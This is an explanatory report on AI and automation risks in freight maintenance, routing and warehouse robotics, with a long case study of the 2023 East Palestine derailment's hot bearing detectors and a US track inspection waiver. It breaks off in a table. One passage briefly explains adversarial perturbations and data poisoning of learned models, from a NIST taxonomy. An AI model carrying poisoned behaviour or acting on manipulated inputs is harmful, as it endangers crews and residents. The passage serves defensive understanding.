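# Operational risks of AI in freight and logistics: bad data, manipulated models and drifting objectives in maintenance, routing and robotics

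## How freight operators use predictions, route planners and robots, and how these fail

Freight operators carry goods by road, rail, sea and air, and store and sort them along the way. They now use software for much of their daily planning. Predictive maintenance means repairing equipment when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of at fixed intervals. Route planners choose which vehicle serves which customer, in what order and by which roads. In warehouses, a central program directs fleets of robots that carry shelves, bins or parcels.

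Some of this software uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples. Some follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, and much of it combines the two. Bad data can cause errors in either kind. For example, wayside detectors are trackside sensors that check passing trains for defects such as hot bearings. If a detector's reading is too low, a hand-written alarm rule and a learned model will both go wrong, because neither has any other information about the bearing.

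### From sensor to work order

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes how predictive maintenance usually works on trucks. Sensors record quantities such as engine speed and fuel consumption. A telematics unit reads them from the vehicle's internal network and sends them to a central store. There, a model estimates the part's remaining useful life, which is the predicted time or number of operating cycles before it fails. If failure looks imminent, the fleet manager receives an alert and decides whether to write a work order. The researchers tested their own version for one engine part, which the dataset calls only Component X, using records from 33,641 Scania trucks.

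A sensor can break, stick at one value or read consistently low, so data can be wrong before any model runs. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) looks for such faults by comparing each sensor with the others on the same vehicle. A regression model predicts what a healthy sensor would read, given the speed, the torque and four other measurements. Readings far from their predictions count as suspicious, and the method raises an alarm when the number of suspicious readings in a group reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using healthy groups, to limit alarms on them to 5%. If no threshold meets that limit, the method sets one larger than the number of readings in the group, so the check can never raise an alarm. An operator who did not know this would take the lack of alarms to mean that the sensors were healthy.

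Data can also go wrong on the way from the truck to the central store. The counters in the Scania data add up wear and use, as an odometer does, so they should only rise. Dimidov and colleagues found that some readings dropped briefly and recovered, typically after a sensor error or a temporary system fault, while others fell and stayed down. A lasting drop can occur when a software update changes what an engine control unit records, or when a telematics unit loses its connection for a while. The researchers' script smoothed over the brief drops and added the lost amount back after the lasting ones. They also suspected false increases, but these are hard to detect because the counters normally rise with wear.

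The model uses only the latest reading from each truck. It therefore needs little computing power, but it ignores earlier readings and so cannot learn to spot a sudden deterioration. Its most influential input was the time step, which is the reading's position in the truck's record, rather than any sensor measurement. Middling to low time steps raised the predicted chance of imminent failure. The model may therefore have partly learned when trucks entered and left the study, which would not carry over to another fleet.

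A threshold turns the estimate into a decision, which can be wrong in two ways. A missed failure is a real fault that the system flags too late or not at all, and a false alarm is an alert for sound equipment. Moving the threshold usually reduces one but increases the other. On a standard set of turbofan engine data, the model in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) missed 1 of 25 engines that needed maintenance and gave 3 false alarms when the threshold was 30 remaining cycles. At 20 cycles it missed none, but its false alarm rate was somewhat higher. Lowering the threshold also redefines which engines need maintenance and gives the workshop ten fewer cycles to act, so the paper's description of the 20-cycle policy as more cautious is debatable.

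The last step is the work order. Even a correct prediction does not prevent a failure if no inspection follows, which can happen when the manager doubts the alert, the workshop has no free bay, or the spare part is a week away.

### From order to route

A route planner starts with a road map, a profile of every vehicle and a list of orders, each with an address, a weight, a delivery window and sometimes a hazard class. It estimates travel times from past trips and live traffic reports, often with a learned model. A solver, which usually uses conventional mathematics rather than machine learning, then searches for a low-cost set of routes. Drivers receive their routes on a screen, and the planner may revise them during the day as new vehicle positions and traffic reports come in.

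Each of these inputs can be wrong. In Transport Topics' *AI Adoption Raises Stakes for Data Security*, Marc El Khoury, chief executive of the trucking company Aifleet, says that load data often arrives incomplete or contradictory. The vehicle profile may describe the previous day's trailer, and the map may lack a new weight limit. Jamming can block satellite positioning signals, and spoofing can replace them with false ones. Travel-time estimates that are accurate in an ordinary week may be badly wrong in a snowstorm. El Khoury also complains about software that assumes operations will go to plan, and says that many algorithms ignore edge cases, which can lock a fleet into unsafe assumptions.

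The solver's task has a name, the vehicle routing problem: find the cheapest set of routes that serves all customers within given limits. In a simple form, the solver minimises

$$C = \sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ijk}$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ equals 1 if vehicle $k$ drives directly from stop $i$ to stop $j$, and 0 if it does not. The term $c_{ij}$ is the cost of that leg in money, time or fuel. Taken alone, the formula has a useless answer: send nobody anywhere, at a cost of zero. Constraints rule this out. Every customer must get exactly one visit, every vehicle must start and finish at a depot, and no load may exceed the vehicle's capacity. Freight brings further constraints:

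- Time windows: if customer $j$ accepts deliveries between $a_j$ and $b_j$, the arrival time must satisfy $a_j \le t_j \le b_j$.
- Vehicle height: $x_{ijk} = 0$ whenever the height of vehicle $k$ exceeds the lowest clearance on the leg from $i$ to $j$.
- Dangerous goods: $x_{ijk} = 0$ whenever vehicle $k$ carries goods that a road or tunnel on that leg prohibits.
- Driving hours: $\sum_{i,j} \tau_{ij}\,x_{ijk} \le D$, where $\tau_{ij}$ is the driving time of a leg and $D$ is the driver's legal limit.

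Suppose a road on one leg floods, and let $z = 1$ if it is flooded and $z = 0$ if it is dry. If $z$ appears neither in the cost nor in any constraint, the solver has the same routes at the same costs in both cases, so it returns the same plan. A better solver does not help, because it only finds the lowest-cost permitted plan more reliably. If other drivers avoid the flooded road, it can look free of traffic, which lowers $c_{ij}$ and may lead the solver to send more trucks there.

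The height rule works only if the software has a clearance for every bridge. If it treats a blank entry as "no limit", it will let a 4.2-metre truck take a route under a 3.9-metre bridge whose clearance is missing. Some route planners also replace firm limits with penalties, so that each minute of lateness counts against a route instead of ruling it out. This is reasonable for lateness, but if a low bridge also carries only a penalty, the planner will send the truck under it when the detour is long enough to carry a larger penalty.

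### Robots in the warehouse

Warehouse robots pose a related problem over metres and seconds. In a common design, a central program divides the floor or storage grid into cells. It assigns each task to a robot, plans a path and reserves the cells along it for the times the robot will cross them, so that no two robots hold the same cell at once. The robots report their positions by radio, and the program replans when one stops or runs low on charge. Where people share the floor, the program can close an area before anyone enters it, and robots often carry sensors to avoid collisions. Most of this is conventional scheduling, and learned models are used mainly to recognise and grip items. The reservations depend on accurate positions. If a robot slips half a cell or drops its load, the program keeps sending other robots through a space that its records show as empty.

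### How many firms use these tools

Official figures show that freight uses AI less than most other industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of US firms used AI in some business function in early May 2026, as did 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), which draws on the same survey, puts transportation below 10%. In Europe, 20% of all companies used AI in 2025, but the share was generally below 12% in a group of sectors that includes transport and storage, according to Eurostat figures in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

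A count of firms gives a haulier with three trucks the same weight as a national carrier. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who also used the Census survey, found that the share of all US firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting would presumably raise the figure for transport too. However, their paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, also lists distribution among the business functions least likely to use AI.

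Industry surveys give much higher numbers. Weidmann, Distler and colleagues surveyed 84 experts at logistics providers for the consultancy BCG in January 2026 (*AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward*, 2026). About 40% reported using AI beyond pilots, and one in ten had built it into core operations at scale. Transport planning was the most common use, at 64%, though that figure must include pilots or plans. A survey of more than 2,000 professionals found that 55.5% of warehouses use route optimisation, 48.4% use predictive maintenance and 56.4% use automated picking (Automated Warehouse, *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce*). Mecalux, which ran the survey with a laboratory at MIT, sells warehouse systems. Heavy Duty Trucking cites a survey in which 70% of companies had adopted AI.

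The gap probably comes from differences in who responds and what counts as using AI. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to 20%, as Garcia Luna notes. None of these official figures separates maintenance models or route planners from other AI, and a firm that has run a route optimiser for fifteen years may not call it AI.

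The most informative figures on predictive maintenance in trucking come from a 2026 survey of private fleets by the truck-leasing company Fleet Advantage, reported in FleetOwner's *AI execution gap*. In the survey, 87.1% of fleets used generative AI for office work, but only 9.7% fed telematics data into AI models. Another 51.6% collected telematics data without connecting it to any AI tool, and 64.5% struggled with inaccurate data. The sample was probably small, since nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of respondents out of 31. Even so, the results are closer to the official figures than the vendors' headlines are, and they suggest that many fleets will connect their data to models before cleaning it.

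### Faulty data, manipulation and drift

One of the three kinds of failure in the freight cases is faulty data, which lack integrity although nobody meant any harm. Data have integrity when they are accurate, current, complete and unaltered at the time a system uses them. Security advice tends to concentrate on "unaltered". *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash no longer matches the original. This check detects tampering in storage or in transit, but it can't detect a wrong reading from a faulty thermometer, because the reading arrives unaltered.

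Manipulation means that someone causes the error on purpose. An attacker can alter what a system receives while it is in use. If the system uses a learned model, the attacker can apply an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to make the output wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed-limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns, and the finished model carries the fault into use even when its later inputs are genuine. Spoofing a satellite signal works on any system that relies on the position, with or without a learned model.

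Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks and leave ordinary inaccuracy outside their scope, so an operator who works only from a list of attacks will miss the broken sensor and the outdated map. Faults and attacks can be hard to tell apart from the control room, because a false temperature looks the same on the screen whether corrosion or an intruder caused it, but they need different remedies. A second sensor of the same make may expose a random fault, whereas an intruder who can change one reading may be able to change both.

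Drift is gradual, and the word covers two different problems. The first is model drift, in which a model loses accuracy over time because conditions no longer match its training data. For example, a fleet may buy new engines or move from motorway work to city deliveries, and the patterns the model learned no longer apply. Dimidov and colleagues say their model needs periodic retraining for this reason. Operators can detect model drift by comparing predictions with what happened, provided they keep a record.

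Optimisation drift is a growing gap between what a system optimises and the purpose it was meant to serve. The term is not standard, but the idea is close to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a carrier might adjust its alarm threshold every month to reduce workshop hours. The hours fall, but brakes wear further before anyone inspects them, and no report shows this because the carrier measures only hours. The model may still predict wear as accurately as it did on its first day, so retraining, the usual remedy for model drift, would not fix the problem. It could even make it worse, because a more accurate model lets the carrier run brakes closer to their wear limit.

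### What an error costs

A false alarm typically means an inspection and some hours off the road, while a missed failure can mean a tow, a damaged engine and a late delivery. In the competition that used the Scania data, a false alarm on a healthy truck carried a penalty of 7 to 10 points, and judging a worn part healthy carried one of 200 to 500, depending on how close the part was to failing.

Under these penalties, a model scores better by raising alarms often. The test set held 4,903 healthy trucks, and the model that Dimidov and colleagues selected flagged 2,928 of them as about to fail. It caught 51 of the 60 trucks that were about to fail. Its total penalty was 37,733 points, 82% of it from false alarms on healthy trucks. On the same scale, flagging no trucks would score 56,100 and flagging every truck would score 49,671, which is also the score the researchers list for one earlier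 entry in the competition. They concede that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance back into something like routine checks.

How good a detector is thus depends on the price of its errors. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a simple formula for the expected cost per real fault:

$$C(\kappa) = \kappa\,\frac{R(1-P)}{P} + (1-R)$$

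Recall, $R$, is the share of real faults that the detector catches. Precision, $P$, is the share of its alarms that are correct. The ratio $\kappa$ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed failure, which is set to 1 here. The term with $\kappa$ is the cost of false alarms, and $1-R$ is the cost of missed failures.

If we count any degree of wear as a real fault and any warning, however mild, as an alarm, the model in the Scania results caught 128 of 142 worn trucks and raised 3,147 false alarms. This gives an $R$ of about 0.90, a $P$ of about 0.04 and a cost of roughly $22\kappa + 0.10$. A detector that never raises an alarm has a cost of 1, so the model is worth having only if one missed failure costs more than about 25 false alarms. That seems plausible for a breakdown on a motorway but not for a worn wiper motor. The formula is a simplification, as the paper points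 out, because real costs also depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms for the same fault add to the cost.

These are all commercial considerations. An error becomes a safety matter when it can lead to physical harm, which is also what "safety" means in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This depends on what the part does, what the vehicle is carrying and who is nearby, rather than on the size of the error. A wheel bearing that fails without warning can derail a train, whereas a refrigeration unit that fails without warning spoils a load of fish. It also matters whether there is a fallback, the procedure an operator returns to when an automated system cannot be trusted, and whether the alarm leaves enough time to use it.

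A penalty table built from repair bills and late deliveries leaves out harm to people living beside the track, much as a route planner may lack a flood constraint. A threshold chosen to minimise the total penalty will then not account for that harm. Adding a very large penalty for a missed failure partly corrects this, but it also multiplies false alarms. Each false alarm may put a driver on the hard shoulder or a crew member on the ballast beside a stopped train, and a crew that has found nothing wrong twenty times may inspect less carefully the next time.

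## The East Palestine derailment: a bearing hotter than its detector showed

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, because a wheel bearing on its 23rd car had overheated. A bearing at each end of an axle lets the axle turn freely. When the parts inside start to rub, friction heats them and breaks down the lubricant. If the bearing then seizes, the end of the axle overheats and gives way.

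Of the train's 149 cars, 38 derailed, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials. Three tank cars broke open and a fire started. An evacuation order affected about 2,100 residents for five days, according to the July 2024 accident report by the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator. Nobody died. Three days after the derailment, responders vented and burned vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, from five more tank cars. This was unnecessary, according to *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, summarises its findings.

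### Three readings in thirty miles

The railroad had measured this bearing repeatedly that afternoon. A hot bearing detector is a wayside detector that uses infrared sensors to take the temperature of each bearing as a train passes. It reports the difference from the surrounding air, and a sound bearing typically runs 20 to 25°F above it. Nine detectors between LaCarne and Sebring, Ohio, read the failing bearing at 21 to 44°F, which was warm at times but far from any alarm limit. The last three readings were these:

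| Detector | Time | Miles from previous detector | Reading above the air | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:47 pm | (not needed here) | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 8:13 pm | 10.8 | 103°F | Low-priority message to an off-site desk |
| East Palestine | 8:52 pm | 19.2 | 253°F | Critical alarm to the crew and the desk |

A security camera near the Salem detector filmed flames and sparks coming from the bearing. At 8:46 pm, a camera in New Waterford filmed the bearing glowing. Neither camera belonged to Norfolk Southern, which had no access to the footage at the time.

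The East Palestine detector measured the bearing at 8:52:45, and an automated voice warned the crew by radio 34 seconds later. At the 44 mph recorded there, a train covers about 0.4 miles in that time. The engineer was already braking for a red signal ahead. The train derailed about a minute after the warning.

### The alarm rules and the desk

Norfolk Southern's system had two grades of alert. If a bearing ran more than 200°F above the surrounding air, the system warned both the crew and a monitoring desk. Three lesser conditions produced a message to the desk alone:

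- The reading was above 170°F but no higher than 200°F.
- The bearing was 115°F hotter than its mate, the bearing at the other end of the same axle.
- The bearing's readings rose over several detectors, or jumped between two of them.

This alarm logic was not machine learning. It compared temperatures with fixed limits and applied hand-written rules about how they changed.

The jump at Salem met the last condition, so the system sent the desk a code 953, for a bearing temperature spike. One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, was watching alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network. The analyst told the Federal Railroad Administration that they had been busy with three critical alerts on other trains at about that time and had not noticed the 953.

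Noticing the alert might not have been enough. The analyst was required to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre, but there was no deadline and no provision for anyone else to step in if the analyst failed to respond. Code 853 did require an inspection, but the system issued it only when a bearing had trended hot over several detectors. After a single spike, the train was allowed to keep going. The regulator concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing in time if a code 953 alert had required them to stop and look, and that having only one analyst on duty may also have contributed.

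Replacing the hand-written rules with a learned model would not have changed this part of what happened. Even the best model available could hardly have raised the alert before the reading arrived at 8:13 pm, and the alert would have gone to the same desk under the same instructions.

### The outside and the inside of a bearing

The regulator, the railroad and the manufacturer tested the Sebring, Salem and East Palestine detectors after the accident and found they worked as intended. The detectors' calibration was up to date. The Federal Railroad Administration therefore concluded that the equipment did not contribute to the derailment.

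The NTSB investigators put more weight on what the equipment measures. They attributed the crew's lack of adequate warning to the difficulty of accurately measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the railroad's operating procedures and the spacing between detectors. An infrared sensor reads the bearing's outer surface, which can be much cooler than the interior because the heat comes from parts rubbing inside and has to pass through the steel.

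These conclusions are compatible, since a detector can measure a bearing's surface correctly and still give a poor idea of the temperature inside. The camera footage supports the investigators' point. Steel has to reach about 1,000°F before it glows brightly enough to see, yet six minutes after the camera filmed the glow, the East Palestine detector read 253°F above the air temperature. The steel may have been cooler than 1,000°F, because security cameras can pick up infrared light that people cannot see, and burning grease may explain the flames at Salem. But something in or beside the bearing was probably far hotter than the readings suggested.

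A model trained on such readings inherits the error. Let $T$ be the temperature inside the bearing and $g$ the gap between the inside and the surface. The detector supplies only

$$r = T - g$$

Suppose two bearings both read 103°F, but the interior of one is at 123°F, a gap of 20°F, and the interior of the other is at 503°F, a gap of 400°F. These gaps are invented for illustration. If $r$ is the model's only input, the model must give both bearings the same score. More training data would make its estimate of the average risk at 103°F more precise, but its score still would not show which bearing was about to fail.

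The training labels can make this problem worse. If engineers label a bearing "failing" when a later detector reads it above 200°F, the model learns to predict the detector's readings, including their gap from the temperature inside the bearing. Workshop inspections would give better labels, but railroads mostly pull bearings for inspection because a detector flagged them, so bearings that were hot inside and cool outside would seldom appear among the known failures. Cross-checking sensors can expose a broken one on a truck, but it would not help much here. Every hot bearing detector on the line reads the outside of the bearing, so their readings can match even when they are all too low.

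Acoustic bearing detectors would add information by using microphones to pick up the sounds of internal defects, often before the bearing gets hot. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026), one of the two main systems in North America needs straight track and trains moving at 40 mph or more without braking. The East Palestine train passed seven of its last 11 hot bearing detectors at less than 40 mph. The other system works at speeds as low as 15 mph, but the Federal Railroad Administration describes acoustic detectors as a newer technology that railroads use in only a limited number of places.

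### Acting on the rise between detectors

Trend analysis means acting on the change between readings as well as on their level. Between Sebring and Salem, the bearing warmed by 65°F in 10.8 miles:

$$\frac{103-38}{10.8} \approx 6.0\ \text{°F per mile}$$

At that rate, the bearing would pass the 200°F limit about 16 miles beyond Salem and be $103 + 6.0 \times 19.2 \approx 218$°F above air temperature when it reached East Palestine. Calculating by time instead of distance gives a lower figure. The bearing warmed by 2.5°F a minute, which would put it about 200°F above air temperature after the next 39 minutes. So at 8:13 pm, simple arithmetic was enough to predict that the bearing would likely be at or above the stopping limit by the next detector. It was hotter than either forecast.

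Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and the pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Braking or sunshine can cause a hot reading, which is a reason to wait for a second one before stopping a train, but here the next reading would not come until East Palestine. The jump at Salem was also well outside the bearing's usual variation. The largest rise between neighbouring detectors earlier in the day was 16°F. Speed affects readings too, and the two lowest of the day came in Cleveland, where the train was moving at about 20 mph. But speed cannot explain the Salem jump, because the train passed both Sebring and Salem at 32 mph.

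Trend analysis also removes some of the measurement error. Subtracting one reading from the next gives

$$r_2 - r_1 = (T_2 - T_1) - (g_2 - g_1)$$

If the temperature gap between the inside of a bearing and its surface stays the same, the surface temperature rises as much as the inside temperature. In a bearing that is failing quickly, the inside is likely to heat faster than the surface, so the gap widens and the measured rise is smaller than the rise inside. A trend rule should therefore respond even to modest measured rises, particularly where the next detector is far away.

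Before the accident, each of the six largest US railroads, known as Class I railroads, used its own trend rules. The railroads and Railinc, the industry's data company, have since compared these algorithms and agreed on a common one, according to *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine*, by the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the railroads' trade body. All six now use the common algorithm alongside their own and have agreed to share the alerts it generates. When a car moves from one railroad to another, the receiving railroad should therefore be able to learn that a bearing has been warming.

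AAR does not state how large a temperature rise triggers the common algorithm, what a crew must do in response, or how soon. In 2023 Norfolk Southern's own trend rule flagged the bearing but nobody acted, so the required response matters at least as much as the algorithm.

### Why railroads do not simply lower the threshold

Even if 200°F was too high, a much lower threshold could produce many false alarms for each real fault, because failing bearings are very rare. In a hypothetical example, one million bearings pass a detector and 10 of them are failing. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and raises false alarms for only 0.1% of the 999,990 sound bearings, or about 1,000. The railroad gets about 1,009 alarms in all, or about 112 for each real fault it catches.

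These alarms may still be worth having. With these figures, the cost formula applied earlier to the Scania trucks gives $100\kappa + 0.1$, compared with 1 if the detector never raises an alarm. The detector is therefore worth using if one missed failure costs more than about 111 false alarms, which is surely true of a train carrying flammable liquids through a town.

Now suppose the railroad lowers the threshold until the detector catches all 10 faults, and the false alarm rate rises to 0.5%. False alarms increase from about 1,000 to 5,000, so the railroad makes about 4,000 more stops to catch one more fault. At each stop, someone may have to walk along the train in the dark to find the right axle, and the East Palestine train was 9,309 feet long. A much lower threshold would also give the monitoring desk more alerts to handle, and the analyst there missed the Salem message while dealing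 with three other alerts.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading would be far too high. Most freight cars have eight bearings, so a train of 149 cars has about 1,200, and 11 detectors would take about 13,000 readings. This one train would set off about 13 false alarms in roughly six hours.

Since 1 July 2025, industry rules have required a railroad to take a car out of service when a detector reads a bearing at 170°F, down from 200°F, provided that the railroad confirms the bearing is hotter than others. AAR says this condition is there because sunny weather can make the outside of a sound bearing very hot. Under the rule, a bearing still counts as overheated if it is 95°F hotter than its mate or if a manual reading gives 200°F or more.

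The lower limit would not have changed anything on 3 February 2023, because no detector measured the bearing at between 170 and 200°F. Comparing the bearing with its mate would probably not have helped either. If the mate was running at a normal 20 to 25°F above the air, the difference at Salem was about 80°F, below both the industry rule's 95°F and Norfolk Southern's alert threshold of 115°F. Of the tests described here, only the trend rule could have stopped the train at Salem.

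### More detectors and cameras

After the derailment, the Class I railroads agreed to reduce the average distance between detectors to about 15 miles, except on routes with more advanced monitoring. The industry had previously recommended a maximum of 40 miles on its main hazardous-materials routes. The Minnesota Department of Transportation, citing the trade body, reports that the agreement has led to about 1,000 new detectors.

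A detector 15 miles beyond Salem would have stood almost exactly where the New Waterford camera filmed the bearing glowing. If the surface warmed steadily between Salem and East Palestine, that detector would have read about 220°F and warned the crew about six minutes earlier. If the warming sped up near the end, the reading would have been lower, and a warning might have depended on the new 170°F limit. But the agreement's 15-mile target is an average, which the gaps from Sebring to Salem (10.8 miles) and from Salem to East Palestine (19.2 miles) already met, so the target would not in itself have required a detector in New Waterford.

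Closer spacing also helps less when a bearing fails quickly. Once a bearing reaches a critical temperature, it can fail in as little as three minutes, according to an industry website that the Minnesota study cites. A train at 50 mph covers 2.5 miles in that time. The industry's voluntary guidance partly accounts for this risk when trains carry large amounts of hazardous materials. If a detector reports a bearing defect that a visual inspection does not confirm, the train must stay at or below 30 mph until it passes the next detector or reaches a terminal for a mechanical inspection. This precaution is sensible because a bearing can look sound from outside while it is failing.

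There is reasonably good evidence that hot bearing detectors broadly work. The Minnesota Department of Transportation cites federal research that identifies their wide use as a key factor in an 81% fall in accidents related to axles and bearings since the 1980s. But a comparison over four decades cannot separate the effect of the detectors from that of better bearings and maintenance, and it does not show how many failures the present detectors miss. Measuring that would have required records of alarms and outcomes. Railroads treated detector locations and performance data as sensitive and did not provide them, so the study presents its quantitative results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The federal accident database does not fill the gap, because it excludes events that cause less than about $12,000 in damage and so misses many minor derailments and near misses.

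Railroads are also installing inspection portals, structures beside and over the track that photograph every side of a railcar as it passes at normal speed. Unlike the 2023 alarm rules, the portals use AI. Algorithms search thousands of images per car for possible defects, and human experts review what the algorithms flag. The portals don't inspect the track, where a US waiver now permits fewer visual checks. AAR says portals are expanding across key corridors, while the Minnesota study found them in limited use nationally, with several railroads still exploring pilots.

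Neither gives figures for how many defects portals catch or miss. Ordinary photographs can show a crack or a missing part but little of the inside of a bearing, so portals can supplement hot bearing detectors but not replace them. False alarms are a problem here too. If a portal takes 2,000 images per car and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a 149-car train would give reviewers about 300 false flags. With too few reviewers, a real defect could wait unseen in the queue, much as the Salem alert did.

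### Voluntary standards or federal rules

No federal rule yet requires hot bearing detectors or governs how railroads respond to them. When the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published its accident report in 2024, it did not regulate the location, installation, operation or maintenance of wayside detectors unless they connected to a signalling system, according to Progressive Railroading. The FRA had issued safety advisories recommending measures such as real-time trend analysis, but these do not bind railroads. It had also examined Norfolk Southern, and in August 2023 it published several concerns about the railroad's use of hot bearing detectors and recommended ways to make its procedures more resilient (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024).

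Congress has come closer to acting. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), describes a mandate for defect detection technology, with more frequent detectors near dense urban areas. On 21 May 2026, a House committee voted to add the bill to a larger transport funding package, according to Progressive Railroading's *House T&I committee approves BUILD America 250 Act* (2026). But in July, Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees involved, was leaning against attaching rail safety measures to an extension of the existing transport law, according to Ogozalek and Marquette's *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway* (2026). In October, the News and Sentinel was still calling for action in its editorial *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026).

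Some states, including Ohio, have set their own detector requirements, and in 2000 a federal court upheld California's requirement for detectors every 30 miles. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation, a later federal rule could override stricter state standards unless the state showed, among other things, that a local hazard made them necessary.

The railroads argue that they have already improved safety without a mandate, pointing to the new detectors, the common algorithm and the lower threshold, all introduced while the bill was still in Congress. AAR adds that accident and derailment rates are near historic lows. Railroads and other businesses also object that the bill would cost billions of dollars and raise consumer prices, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included in transportation*.

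Detectors probably account for only part of that cost. At the $200,000 to $350,000 per site that suppliers quoted for the Minnesota study, another 1,000 detectors would cost $200 million to $350 million, plus upkeep. The bill text proposed in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026) also has sections on long trains, high-hazard trains, inspections and blocked crossings. The cost objection is stronger for small railroads. The Minnesota study found that their detector costs can exceed the measurable safety benefits in the first years.

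The investigators based their case for national detector rules partly on a second derailment. On 10 May 2023, three months after East Palestine, nine cars of another Norfolk Southern train derailed in New Castle, Pennsylvania. This time the investigation did find a faulty hot bearing detector, which had been miswired, along with problems in the crew's performance and the monitoring desk's procedures. NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment* lists subjects that federal regulations do not cover, including the testing, inspection and maintenance of detectors, their wiring plans and settings, staff training and operating procedures. The investigators believe national rules would give railroads and shippers common expectations and make operations safer and more consistent.

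The FRA has often been slow to act on NTSB recommendations. It had acted on just five of 81, according to a journalism centre's analysis reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

The railroads have a point about fixed numbers. A 170°F alarm requirement would not have stopped the East Palestine train, even though a law passed in 2023 imposing only that would have looked like a response to the derailment. But the investigators also want rules on testing, staffing and response, and the case for those is stronger. Both 2023 derailments involved weaknesses in the railroad's procedures, and outsiders have little way to check whether the voluntary improvements work. Minnesota spent about $250,000 on its study and still could not confirm how many detectors the state has or where they are. The railroads' security concerns are a reason not to publish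 such data, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator, which could inspect alarm records and detector tests in confidence.

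## Automated track inspection: fewer visual checks under a US waiver

Railroads can largely choose how they monitor bearings, but federal rules set how often they must inspect their track. A qualified inspector must visually inspect busy main lines at least twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle. On 5 December 2025 the FRA granted a five-year waiver that lets railroads drop one of the two weekly inspections on lines where a machine also measures the track at least once a month. If the machine finds too many faults, the requirement for a second inspection automatically returns.

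### What the machines measure

A track geometry measurement system is a set of optical and inertial sensors on a railcar or locomotive that measures the gauge (the distance between the rails) and how straight and level the rails are. Many systems ride in ordinary freight trains without a crew of their own, so railroads can measure track without closing it. Existing standards require a reading at least every two feet, and measurements from repeat runs at the same place and speed must agree to within an eighth of an inch, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024).

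A computer compares each reading with a fixed limit. Federal rules sort track into classes by speed, and the faster classes have tighter limits. On class 4 track, freight trains may run at 60 mph and the rails may be at most 57.5 inches apart. On class 3 track, the limits are 40 mph and 57.75 inches. If the rails on class 4 track are 57.6 inches apart, the railroad must repair the defect or slow its trains to 40 mph. At 57.8 inches, the track also fails the limits for classes 3 and 2, so trains may go no faster than 10 mph until someone repairs it. The FRA calls a defect that lowers the track by two or more classes a "multiclass drop".

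Those two gauge limits are only a quarter of an inch apart. The systems measure gauge to within 0.04 inches, while an inspector with good hand tools is more likely to be within an eighth of an inch, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021).

Comparing readings with limits does not require machine learning. Railroads use learned models elsewhere in track inspection, for example to identify track components in camera images, but the waiver does not depend on them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, describes such newer tools as not yet proven to be as accurate or reliable as visual inspection. In The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, Tony Cardwell, president of the track workers'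 union, calls the geometry systems "a glorified tape measure", which is a harsh but fairly accurate description.

A geometry system will not detect a missing bolt, a cracked rail, a tree across the line or a rotting tie that still holds the rails in place. According to the same report to Congress, no combination of available technologies could find every defect that the safety rules cover. The Association of American Railroads (2025) agrees that people are best at checking vegetation, turnouts (where tracks divide) and frogs (the castings where one rail crosses another).

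According to the National Academies, railroads reported 549 derailments from 2015 to 2019 in which bad ties or fasteners let the gauge widen, 416 from three kinds of broken rail and 164 from worn or broken switch points. A geometry system can measure a widening gauge, and separate rules require railroads to test the inside of rails with other equipment, but finding worn or broken switch points depends mostly on inspectors.

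### Six test programmes

In 2018 the FRA let BNSF, one of the largest US railroads, test more frequent machine inspections with fewer visual ones. Five other railroads followed. Each test ran in phases, and a railroad had to meet safety targets before starting the next phase. FRA inspectors made their own visual inspections at the start, checked reported defects in the field and compared the railroads' measurements with those from the agency's survey cars.

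| Railroad | Length of test | Last phase reached |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 28 months | 5 of 5 |
| Norfolk Southern | 18 months | 3 of 3 |
| Canadian National | 31 months | 3 of 4 |
| Union Pacific | 29 months | 2 of 2 |
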